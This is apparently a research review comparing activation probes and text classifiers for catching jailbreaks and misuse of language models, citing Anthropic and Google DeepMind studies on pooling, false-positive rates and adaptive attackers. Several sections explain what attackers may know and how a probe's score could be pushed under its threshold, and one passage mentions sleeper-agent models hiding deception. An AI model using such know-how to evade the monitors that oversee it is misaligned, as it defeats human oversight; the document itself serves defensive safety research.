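# Activation monitors and output classifiers against attackers who adapt to them

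## What the two kinds of monitor read, and what an attacker may know

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computer systems. But users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusals. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training is not robust enough on its own. Google and Anthropic therefore also run monitors, which check the traffic and can stop an answer or alert the provider.

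A text classifier is a separate model that reads the text going into or coming out of the guarded model and classifies it as harmful or harmless. An activation monitor reads the numbers that the guarded model computes while it processes that text. Researchers disagree about which is harder to evade, especially for an adaptive attacker, who uses knowledge of the monitor, or feedback from it or a copy of it, to build or choose the attack. Some expect activations to be harder to disguise than text. Others put more trust in a capable text classifier, and a third group doubts that any fixed detector will keep working once the attacker knows it.

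### One request, from prompt to answer

When a user sends a question of 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for that token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each activation, according to the architecture printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), so the question alone produces 12,400 activations. If the answer is 600 tokens long, the model writes it one token at a time, and each new token goes through the same layers.

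An input classifier reads the 200 tokens of the question and can classify it before the answer begins. An output classifier reads only the 600 tokens of the answer. An exchange classifier reads both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes an exchange classifier that first classifies the question alone, then classifies the exchange again after each batch of answer tokens, so it can stop the answer partway through. Because it also reads the question, it has a better chance than an output classifier of catching answers whose meaning depends on the question.

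An activation monitor reads a model's internal activations at one or more layers, during the question, the answer or both. The activations for an answer token depend on all the tokens before it, including the question. A monitor that reads them therefore has indirect access to the whole exchange, and the fair comparison is with an exchange classifier. Compared with an output classifier, the monitor has the advantage of access to the question, which is separate from any benefit of using activations.

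Two of the main industrial studies tested only monitors that read the prompt. One is by Kramár and colleagues. The other is *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who gave practical reasons for the choice. A prompt monitor receives exactly the text that the guarded model receives, which makes shared computation easy to compare, and prompts make up the great majority of all tokens that a provider processes. Both studies measured how well each kind of monitor recognises a harmful request, but not how well it recognises a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

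### From activations to a verdict

The usual activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from exchanges they have labelled harmful or harmless. A linear probe is the simplest sort. For each token it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a learned vector of the same length and b is a learned constant. The product w · h measures how far the activation points along w, and w is what researchers mean by the probe's direction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. Many probes read one layer near the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Anthropic's 2026 probe joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, so an attacker who wanted to know "the layer" would have to know about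 every one of them.

A probe of this kind gives one score per token, but the provider needs one decision per exchange. Some rule has to pool the scores, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the threshold is 3. Ten harmful tokens in a row score +5 each, and the remaining harmless tokens score −1 each.

- The mean of all scores is −0.94, far below the threshold. The monitor misses the attack because the harmless tokens drown it.
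- The maximum is 5, so the monitor catches the attack. It would also flag a harmless prompt in which a single token happened to score 5.
- An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token, m = α × (new score) + (1 − α) × (old m), and the monitor compares the highest value of m with the threshold. With α = 0.5, one stray token at +5 lifts m only to 2, and the next one in a row lifts it to 3.5. The monitor ignores the isolated spike and catches the attack.

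Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, filled with code and up to about a million tokens long. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of the attacks. The moving average cut the misses to 1.73% but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, and a variant that took the maximum missed none but flagged 43.97%. The design they selected weights tokens within short windows and uses the highest-scoring window; it missed 3.03% and flagged 1.23%. The mean does well for other targets. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, such as medical ones, where the evidence is often spread over every token. The mean was among the best rules for this task, and the maximum did well on only one dataset.

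Monitoring an answer while it streams is harder because the monitor must score parts of an exchange, but the training label covers the whole exchange. If an answer turns harmful at token 300, ordinary training would push the probe to score the 299 harmless tokens before it as somewhat suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training and giving the most weight to the positions the probe scores as most harmful. In use, they switch to a moving average, which needs only one stored number.

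### What each kind costs

A probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the computation needed by a probe and an external classifier, using Gemma 3 rather than their own models. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, counting one multiplication and one addition for each number in each layer's activation. A small external classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token.

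The larger figure is correct. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,884 million parameters for the language part of the 4B model, and doubling that gives 7.8 billion operations. The smaller figure is wrong because the paper assumes 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, but Ji's printout and a copy of the configuration file posted on Hugging Face both give 62 and 5,376. With those values the probe needs about 667,000 operations, which shrinks the gap from roughly 21,000-fold to 12,000-fold but still leaves the probe's added computation negligible.

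Larger text classifiers are expensive to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the added cost of guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an added cost of about 1% for a cascade, in which a probe screens everything and a text classifier reads only the suspicious cases. Cost limits how much traffic a provider can check and how strong a model it can use, but it is not evidence of how well a monitor withstands attack.

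### How to count the errors

Suppose that 100,000 exchanges pass a monitor in a day and 100 of them contain harmful answers. At one threshold, the monitor flags 80 of the harmful exchanges and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags, is 80%, and its evasion rate, the share that it misses, is 20%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, is 1%. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. If the provider raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1%, false alarms fall to about 100 a day, but recall may also fall, say to 50%, which would raise the evasion rate to 50%.

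An evasion rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. A monitor that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero. Monitors should be compared at the same false-positive rate, and that rate should be low because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they counted an error on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, so their percentages should not be compared directly with Anthropic's.

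Some papers instead use the AUROC as their main measure, the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no provider would use. In tests by Aremu and colleagues, an ordinary activation probe had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.97 on one family of jailbreaks but still missed 33% of the harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. McKenzie and colleagues found that, at the same false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though many more errors are tolerable when a flag only triggers a closer look.

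A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.71% of legitimate questions about computer security, which resemble attacks. A monitor with a low average false-alarm rate may therefore still be a nuisance to people who work in the field it monitors.

### When an attack succeeds

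An attacker needs an answer that is both useful and unflagged, but disguising the exchange to avoid being flagged tends to make the model worse at its task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attack methods that disguise the exchange. The difference between these results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

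The same researchers judge whether an answer is useful by having language models write a list of criteria for each question and then grade the answers against it. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. Their main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new strategy for each question. For streamed answers, they count an attack as defeated if the classifier flags it at any point. They concede that this may understate the attackers' success, since the flag can come after the useful part of the answer has been sent.

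Evasion rates cover only half of the double condition. If 100 attempts yield 30 harmful answers and the monitor misses 12 of them, the evasion rate is 40% but the attack success rate is 12%. Aremu and colleagues report evasion rates in tables that label them "ASR", the usual abbreviation for attack success rate, and many readers will mistake them for the share of all attempts that succeed.

### What the attacker may know

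The same monitor can look strong or hopeless depending on what the testers gave the attacker.

| The attacker has | This allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the monitor | Attacks aimed at the model's refusals, some of which pass the monitor by luck |
| The method only | Guesses about what such a design handles badly |
| A surrogate, a stand-in that he trains or downloads | Unlimited private rehearsal |
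| Yes-or-no feedback from the deployed monitor | Trial and error on the real target, where the provider can observe it |
| The deployed monitor's scores | The same, with a measure of how close each attempt came |
| Its layer, direction and weights | Exact calculation of its verdict, and of how a change in the input would alter it |

Realistically, an attacker knows at least the method, since providers publish a good deal about it. Anthropic's paper gives the probe's formula, its use of all layers and its training objective, but not the learned direction. Whether the attacker gets yes-or-no feedback depends on what the provider does with a flag. Users can see that an attempt has failed if the monitor cuts off the answer, but they get no feedback if it silently records the answer for later review. Aremu and colleagues assume a monitor that records silently.

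Some steps between these levels of attacker knowledge are easier than others. Many guard models, which are text classifiers released for general use, are free to download. Aremu and colleagues point out that if a provider deploys one unchanged, the attacker's surrogate is an exact copy. The attacker then goes straight from the third row of the table to the last. A good surrogate for an activation monitor is harder to get if the guarded model is secret, because the attacker can't access its activations and must train the surrogate on another model. This obstacle disappears if the guarded model is open.

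Papers also use "adaptive" for attacks that rely on very different amounts of knowledge. Aremu and colleagues reserve it for attacks built using the output of some version of the monitor. The "adaptive red teaming" set of Kramár and colleagues consists of attacks that a language model rewrote in a single attempt, and belongs near the top of the table. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on prompts from red-teamers who were attacking other classifiers and knew nothing of the probes. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack.

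## The case for reading activations

An attacker has to write a request that the monitor misses but the model understands. Disguised wording may mislead a text classifier, but supporters of activation monitors argue that to give a useful answer, the model must still work out what the user wants in its activations. A monitor that reads those activations can look for the request's meaning after the model has decoded it.

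Anthropic calls its probes "harder to fool" because, it says, an attacker can trick a model's final output but would find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal representations. Before it used probes against misuse, the company made a similar argument in a post about sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. It suggested that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception, so its activations could expose it even when its text looked innocent. In misuse, however, the deceiver is the user rather than the model, and the user writes the prompt and so has some influence over every activation that follows.

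To keep costs down, a text classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, so it may not understand a request that the larger model can follow. A probe can use everything the larger model has computed. Probes also benefit from secrecy, because outsiders usually can't see the activations of a closed model.

A request that the model understands must leave some trace in its activations, but a linear probe measures only one direction, which it learned from a limited set of examples. A disguise missing from those examples may leave its trace in a direction the probe doesn't measure. The case for reading activations therefore depends on how well the learned direction generalizes to requests unlike the training data.

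### Whether the original computation matters

If activations are valuable because they come before the text and cause it, a monitor should do better with the activations that produced an answer than with activations from a later reading of the same exchange. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave models questions with two possible answers and added a hint that favoured one of them. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, the hint was an instruction planted in data the model had retrieved.

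The monitor was a small set of extra trained weights that switched on after the exchange had ended and could draw on all the model's stored computations, which made it much more flexible than a linear probe. The researchers first checked that it could detect something absent from the text. They added a random vector to the model's activations, with a positive or negative sign, and the monitor learned to identify the sign.

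They then had the same model process each exchange again in an altered form. One version paraphrased the prompt, another put the exact words of the whole exchange into a single user message, and the third kept the words and layout but added a system prompt. They trained a separate monitor on each version to predict what had happened in the original run. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the AUROC on the main task was 0.96 for the monitor trained on the original run, 0.95 for each of the two trained on versions that kept the exact words, and 0.88 for the one trained on the paraphrase. The monitor trained on the original run scored highest for every model on both tasks, but its lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014. Its lead was often larger on a harder group of examples, where rewording the question changed what the model would have answered without the hint.

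Most of the useful information therefore came from having the same model process the same words. A provider could get nearly all of it by running a second copy of the model over the transcript, which would take far more compute than a probe but wouldn't need the original activations. The tasks did not involve misuse, and nobody attacked the monitors. Still, the original computation ought to help a good deal in predicting what a model would have done under other conditions. It should help less in recognising a harmful request, since any reader who can understand the request can find it in the text.

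There is also some doubt about what probes pick up. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether signals inside a model identify harmful text or actions before the model produces them, or merely describe the prompt and the situation. They tried three methods on three model families and report negative results for every method. A monitor that screens incoming requests needs only a description of the prompt, which a good text classifier can also supply.

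The study of high-stakes conversations by McKenzie and colleagues shows how much a probe can depend on wording. The researchers wrote roughly 100 difficult test cases by hand. Some harmless requests scored high because of a single alarming word, and their scores dropped when the researchers removed it. Some serious requests scored low because of their tone or vocabulary. The researchers had expected this problem and had removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily, but the probe still made these errors. The protected model may well have represented the meaning of the requests correctly, but the probe's learned direction mixed that meaning with the words that usually went with it.

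### What a larger model's capacity is worth

The best support for the capacity argument comes from Anthropic's 2025 study. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful requests in one dangerous field and half harmless. Claude models wrote the prompts from a set of rules, and the researchers altered many of them to imitate attackers' disguises. The test set contained roughly 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous questions with similar alterations, including some that were not in the training data, and the other 2,500 came from people trying to break an earlier set of safeguards.

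The researchers scored each monitor by its log-space AUROC. In an ordinary AUROC, false-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the total. The log-space version considers only rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them by powers of ten. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. If the area is scaled to run from 0 to 1, it equals the average recall over that range:

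log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ recall(10ᵘ) du, with u running from −3 to −1

Here 10ᵘ is the false-positive rate. Suppose monitor A catches 50% of attacks at any false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1%, and 90% between 1% and 10%. Monitor B catches 70% and 80% in those two ranges. B scores higher on the logarithmic scale, with 0.75 against 0.70. A would score higher on an ordinary scale, with an average recall of 86% against 79%, because the upper range is ten times as wide.

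The researchers used separate classifiers of several sizes, so they could describe each activation monitor by the size of the text classifier it matched. The table gives the computation each method needs as a share of the protected model's computation. Anthropic keeps that model's architecture secret, so the figures for the probes that average scores and for the retrained layer are only illustrations.

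| Activation monitor | Added cost | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using the mean over all tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest text classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe using a moving average | 0.1% | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe read after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a text classifier costing 25% |

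The researchers rate the better probes as comparable to a classifier that costs 2% as much as the protected model. They also retrained a copy of the model's final layer to judge whether a prompt is harmful. This layer processes activations from the layers below, so it is also an activation monitor, though more elaborate than a probe. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear further gain.

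One result supports the capacity argument in particular. On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the monitors with a few retrained layers made much larger errors than fully trained classifiers that matched them on the test set, but they did better on unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger underlying model helped the monitors generalise. A monitor needs to generalise to catch disguises that were not in its training data, and a small text classifier could have trouble doing so.

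The researchers trained each separate classifier on an amount of data proportional to its size, and they warn that much more training, or techniques designed for small models, might change the comparison in favour of small classifiers. A text classifier as large as the protected model also remained slightly better than any of the partly retrained versions. The study therefore shows that reusing activations provides much of a large model's ability with little extra compute, but not that activations contain something an equally large text classifier would miss.

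McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read text. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, which included medical records, requests to use software tools and conversations about mental health. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 and performed about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. But Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probes read, did better than the probes when the researchers asked it to judge the text.

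The probes improved noticeably when trained on as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversations they would later monitor, and with more examples they overtook the large model that judged the text. The researchers did not give the trained text monitors the same extra examples, so it is unclear which kind of monitor would have improved more. They also leave open whether access to activations offers any advantage besides using less compute.

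Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got a result more favourable to probes. The two OpenAI researchers used a version of GPT-4o and tasks that included finding harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages. With enough training data, probes did substantially better than asking the model directly. McKenzie and colleagues think their own result differed because they put more effort into the question they asked the text monitor and because their test conversations were less like the training data. Attackers also try to produce inputs unlike the training data, so the result from McKenzie and colleagues is probably the better guide to an adversarial setting.

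Tillman and Mossing also found that probes worked much better when the model first processed a question about the harm in a passage, especially when there were few training examples or the probes were tested on new kinds of passages. The activations a model produces while answering normally are therefore not always the most useful for a monitor. Getting better ones takes extra computation, which offsets some of the computation that probes save. In Anthropic's study, however, the probe with an added question did no better than a moving average.

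Results from other comparisons are mixed. *AASE*, a project on the Google Research site, supports the link between model size and probe quality. It reports that probes separated the scores of safe and unsafe text by 7.2 standard deviations on a model of 9 billion parameters and by 4.3 on one of 2 billion, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation monitors recognised harmful prompts better than GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. Those general-purpose models had only a written instruction, while probes always learn from labelled examples.

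A more recent comparison was fairer to text classifiers. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four probes and two text classifiers on complete answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.982, and the text classifiers scored 0.995 and 0.996. The difference was more serious in practice, when the researchers set a threshold for each probe and classifier using a separate set of exchanges and aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. On the test data, the probe with the highest recall caught 92.8% of harmful answers but flagged 6.8% of safe ones. A text classifier they trained on the same data as the probe also caught 92.8% of harmful answers but flagged only 0.2% of safe ones.

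This counts against the capacity argument, since the text classifiers had only 4 and 7 billion parameters, while the probes read a model with 32 billion. One possible explanation is that most of the requests were easy to understand. A large model would have had more of an advantage on the disguised prompts in Anthropic's test.

While an answer was still being written, the probes had an advantage over the classifier that had done so well on complete answers. That classifier caught only 57.5% of harmful answers as they streamed and raised at least one false alarm on 16.3% of safe ones. A probe that averaged scores over a moving window caught 91.3% and raised a false alarm on 1.7%. The other text classifier, Qwen3Guard, which was built for streaming, caught 94.8% and raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe answers. It typically raised its first alarm after 3% of a harmful answer, compared with 14%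 for the probe. The probe's delay could matter more than a small difference in recall if a provider wants to stop an answer before the useful part.

### How secrecy and the choice of attacks affect the evidence

Secrecy gives activation monitors only a limited advantage, because a provider can also keep a text classifier private. The text classifier is still easier to imitate, since an attacker can train a surrogate on similar examples without access to the guarded model. McKenzie and colleagues note that targeted attacks on probes often need access to the model's internals, but they still advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

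*Activation Monitoring*, an early paper presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, reports that simple probes were more robust than text classifiers "across all levels of access". If that held generally, probes would keep their advantage even against attackers who knew how they worked, which would settle much of the dispute. But the published abstract does not define the levels of access, name the attacks or give success rates, so a reader can't tell whether the strongest attacker knew the probe's layer and direction, or how hard that attacker tried. The claim is worth testing, but it is much weaker evidence than results with a stated method.

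The same abstract reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, so an attack that got past one was no more likely than other attacks to get past the other. This is useful to a provider who runs both, but it can also make a comparison between them badly misleading.

Suppose a text classifier and a probe each miss 20% of attacks, independently of each other. Red-teamers make 1,000 attempts against the text classifier and keep the 200 that succeed. If researchers then run both monitors on those 200 prompts, the text classifier catches none and the probe catches about 160. The probe looks far better, although the two are equally good. If the red-teamers had attacked the probe instead, the text classifier would have looked better by the same margin. The distortion shrinks as the monitors' errors overlap more, and it disappears if they miss exactly the same attacks.

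A milder form of this problem affects Anthropic's 2025 study. The red-teamers had been attacking Claude 3.5 models guarded by text classifiers and knew nothing of the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not select the prompts for having beaten a text classifier, so the study's text classifiers did not start from zero as in the example. They were also new and trained on different data from the ones the red-teamers had faced. But if text classifiers share some weakness and the red-teamers had found it, that weakness would have lowered the new classifiers' scores without affecting the probes'.

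The selection method could also have made the test easier for every monitor. The researchers kept a red-team prompt only if an output classifier judged the model's response harmful, so attacks that disguised the response well enough to fool this classifier never entered the test set. Such attacks may be among the most dangerous, and the study can't show how either kind of monitor would handle them.

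These biases apply to fewer than 40% of the harmful prompts, because the researchers made the rest by altering fixed questions. Nobody changed those altered prompts in response to a monitor's decisions, and the entire test set was fixed before the probes existed. The comparisons by McKenzie and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues also did not include attackers who adapted to the monitors. All of these studies measure how well a monitor generalises, which is necessary but not sufficient for resisting an adaptive attacker.

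Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn about direct attack partly because a probe is part of the system that the attacker is trying to manipulate. While he searches for a prompt that the model will answer, he is already changing the activations that the probe measures. If he knows the probe, he can look for one change that both gets an answer and evades the probe. A separate classifier has its own weights, so a prompt that works on the guarded model must also get past a second network, which may respond to it quite differently.

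Supporters of activation monitors argue that an attacker who changes the model's activations enough to get past the probe may also spoil the answer he wants, because the model uses those activations to write it. How much he spoils it depends on whether the model needs the direction that the probe measures. If the model can represent the request in other ways that work equally well, the attacker may be able to lower the probe's score with little damage to the answer.

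## The case for a separate classifier that reads text

A probe's score and the guarded model's answer both come from the same activations, so a single change to the prompt can affect both. Supporters of text classifiers therefore want a second language model, with its own weights, to check the exchange. They argue that this model can apply a broad knowledge of language to requests nobody foresaw, while a probe relies only on its training examples. The provider can also improve the second model without changing the guarded one. Finally, the second model checks the text the attacker receives. For an attack to succeed, that text must contain the harmful information in a form the attacker can use, but the guarded model doesn't have to represent that information along the probe's direction.

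### What separate weights change

An attacker who faces a linear probe needs a prompt x whose activations h(x) satisfy

w · h(x) + b < threshold

while the model still computes a harmful answer from the same h(x). If he knows w, he can trace the effect of every change through one network. With a text classifier, the condition becomes C(x, y) < threshold, where y is the answer and C is a different network. A change that lowers C may do nothing to the guarded model's refusals, or may spoil the answer.

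The benefit of a separate classifier depends on how often it and the model fail on the same prompts. Suppose that 10% of an attacker's attempts produce a harmful answer and that the classifier misses 20% of all attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, 2% of attempts succeed. If the classifier misses every prompt that overcomes the model's refusals, 10% succeed, the same as without the classifier.

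Separate weights make it more likely, but don't guarantee, that the classifier's failures will be unrelated to those of the model it guards. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, which probably share much of their training with the Claude models they guard. In the Google DeepMind study described below, the guarded model and the most accurate text monitor are both Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the monitor instructed to detect misuse. A text classifier also reads the attacker's words, so he can try to mislead it directly. If he has its weights, he can trace changes through both networks, which is the same sort of work as tracing them through one, but more of it. The independence argument is strongest against an attacker who has neither the classifier nor a good surrogate for it.

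### Updating one model without the other

When attackers find a weakness in a text classifier, the provider can retrain it or rebuild it on a newer model. Anthropic guarded Claude Opus 4 first with a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and then with one built on Haiku 4.5. A provider can also retrain a probe without changing the guarded model, which takes far less compute than retraining a classifier. But a text classifier is easier to keep when the guarded model changes, because it still reads the same language, while a probe's direction is specific to the old model's weights.

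*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how quickly probes go out of date. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models and left the probes unchanged while the models went through routine updates. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money, cut a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in under 4% of tests. Light fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Across all updates, the typical probe for harmful requests lost 10 points of recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

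Duan tested a correction on 111 out-of-date probes, and it restored all of them. The correction realigns the new activations with the old ones and needs no new labels. The argument that model updates break probes is therefore mostly about maintenance. A provider who fine-tunes a model and forgets to check its probe may open a gap that attackers find by chance, but a careful provider can close it.

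### Unfamiliar inputs

Generalisation matters more, because an attacker looks for inputs the monitor wasn't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models, each time using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

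The researchers then rewrote harmful requests to be about harmless subjects, keeping the same sentence pattern. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. Most of the false alarms disappeared when the researchers paraphrased them, so the probes had evidently learned how the harmful requests in their training data were phrased.

The study did not run a language-model classifier on the same test, and its training data were narrow. A classifier that counted words and short phrases often scored above 95% on the familiar collections, so anything trained on those data could have scored well by relying on wording alone. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same examples might have done so too. The study is a warning about how developers train and test probes, and it supports text classifiers only indirectly.

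Training probes on more datasets helps, but they still do worse on data from a dataset they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. The AUROC of a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912. Yet Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, reports that at equal false-positive rates the probes beat two text classifiers released by Meta, and a Llama model prompted as a judge, on attacks hidden in retrieved data or in an agent's use of tools. Part of the probes' advantage may come from the Meta classifiers' input format, which has no place for a description of the agent's tools.

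Adding a question for the guarded model to consider, as Tillman and Mossing did, also helps probes with unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the guarded model to classify the message, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about four points on datasets missing from the training data. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest, and very small on a Qwen model that was already near the ceiling. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Because the judgement still takes place inside the model the attacker is trying to manipulate, the method gives none of the protection of separate weights.

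In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), text monitors had no clear advantage over probes either. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%, a probe caught 50% of high-stakes requests and a monitor based on the requests' vocabulary caught 38%. In predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, a probe caught 72% of cases and a text monitor 61%, though one would expect a model's activations to reflect its own refusal. On a third task, predicting whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output, each caught about 5%. A looser threshold on that task, meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 19% for the probe and 20% for the text monitor, so a shift in the data can push either kind of monitor past its intended false-alarm rate.

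### Google DeepMind's comparison on cyber misuse

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison on detecting one kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any monitor to detect because people who defend computer systems ask the same questions, and many of the requests resemble ordinary programming ones.

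The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 short prompts, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. Most of the designs are more complex than a linear probe. The one they selected passes each activation through a small two-layer network, and ten separate scoring units then weigh the tokens within windows of ten. For every design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the best. The text monitors were three Gemini models given a fixed instruction and no labelled examples. Eight other instructions were no better, because each reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

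The researchers set each probe's threshold on prompts that they did not use for testing and that differed in kind from the test prompts. The harmless validation prompts, for example, contained no coding requests, while the ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding. The threshold minimises a weighted average of the error rates,

(Σ wᵢ eᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

where each eᵢ is the error rate on one set of prompts. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. The Gemini models simply answered yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust, and the monitors ended up with different false-positive rates.

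| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Same design, highest token scores | Linear probe, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.58% | 16.01% | 8.58% | 8.12% | 13.69% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 10.64% | 2.41% | 3.58% | 70.48% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives | 20.65% | 33.87% | 42.46% | 22.97% | 47.56% |
| Conversations of several turns | 13.51% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 22.01% | 63.32% |
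| Very long prompts | 6.06% | 13.42% | 3.03% | 1.73% | 99.13% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Legitimate security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% | 12.75% | 11.41% |
| Very long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.23% | 1.85% | 0.5% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but twice as many of the narratives. Known jailbreaks apply a fixed alteration that often leaves much of the original request intact, while the narratives change its whole setting. If this difference explains the results, it supports the view that a language model is better than a probe at detecting harmful requests whose surface has changed completely.

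Much of the gap on narratives, however, comes from how readily each monitor flags text. Flash flagged 14.09% of legitimate security questions, more than twice the selected probe's 6.71%. A version of the probe that pooled the highest token scores instead of using windows flagged 12.75% of those questions and missed 22.97% of the narratives, almost level with Flash. The researchers did not select it because it still raised more false alarms on ordinary traffic and its results varied more between training runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a closer comparison with the selected probe, because both flagged 6.71% of the security questions. Pro missed 33.87% of the narratives, against the probe's 42.46%, and raised fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, but it missed four times as many known jailbreaks.

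The overall ranking depends on how much a provider minds false alarms. Under the weights above, Flash had an average error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. The researchers had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%, but the probe missed 69.61% of the narratives. The researchers raised the weight because the monitors were missing so many attacks.

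The linear probe with mean pooling performed very poorly on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training for larger probes. On a set of unrelated classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for an equally simple linear method from earlier work. A more elaborate probe that averaged over the whole text also did badly on long prompts, missing 87.88% of attacks. After training on long prompts, a probe of that type missed only 1.34%, but the training cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, missed 55.41% of the long attacks and 41.76% of the narratives, about as many narratives as the selected probe missed. The claim that language models generalise better therefore holds for a fairly capable model, but less clearly for the small ones that a provider can afford to run on all its traffic.

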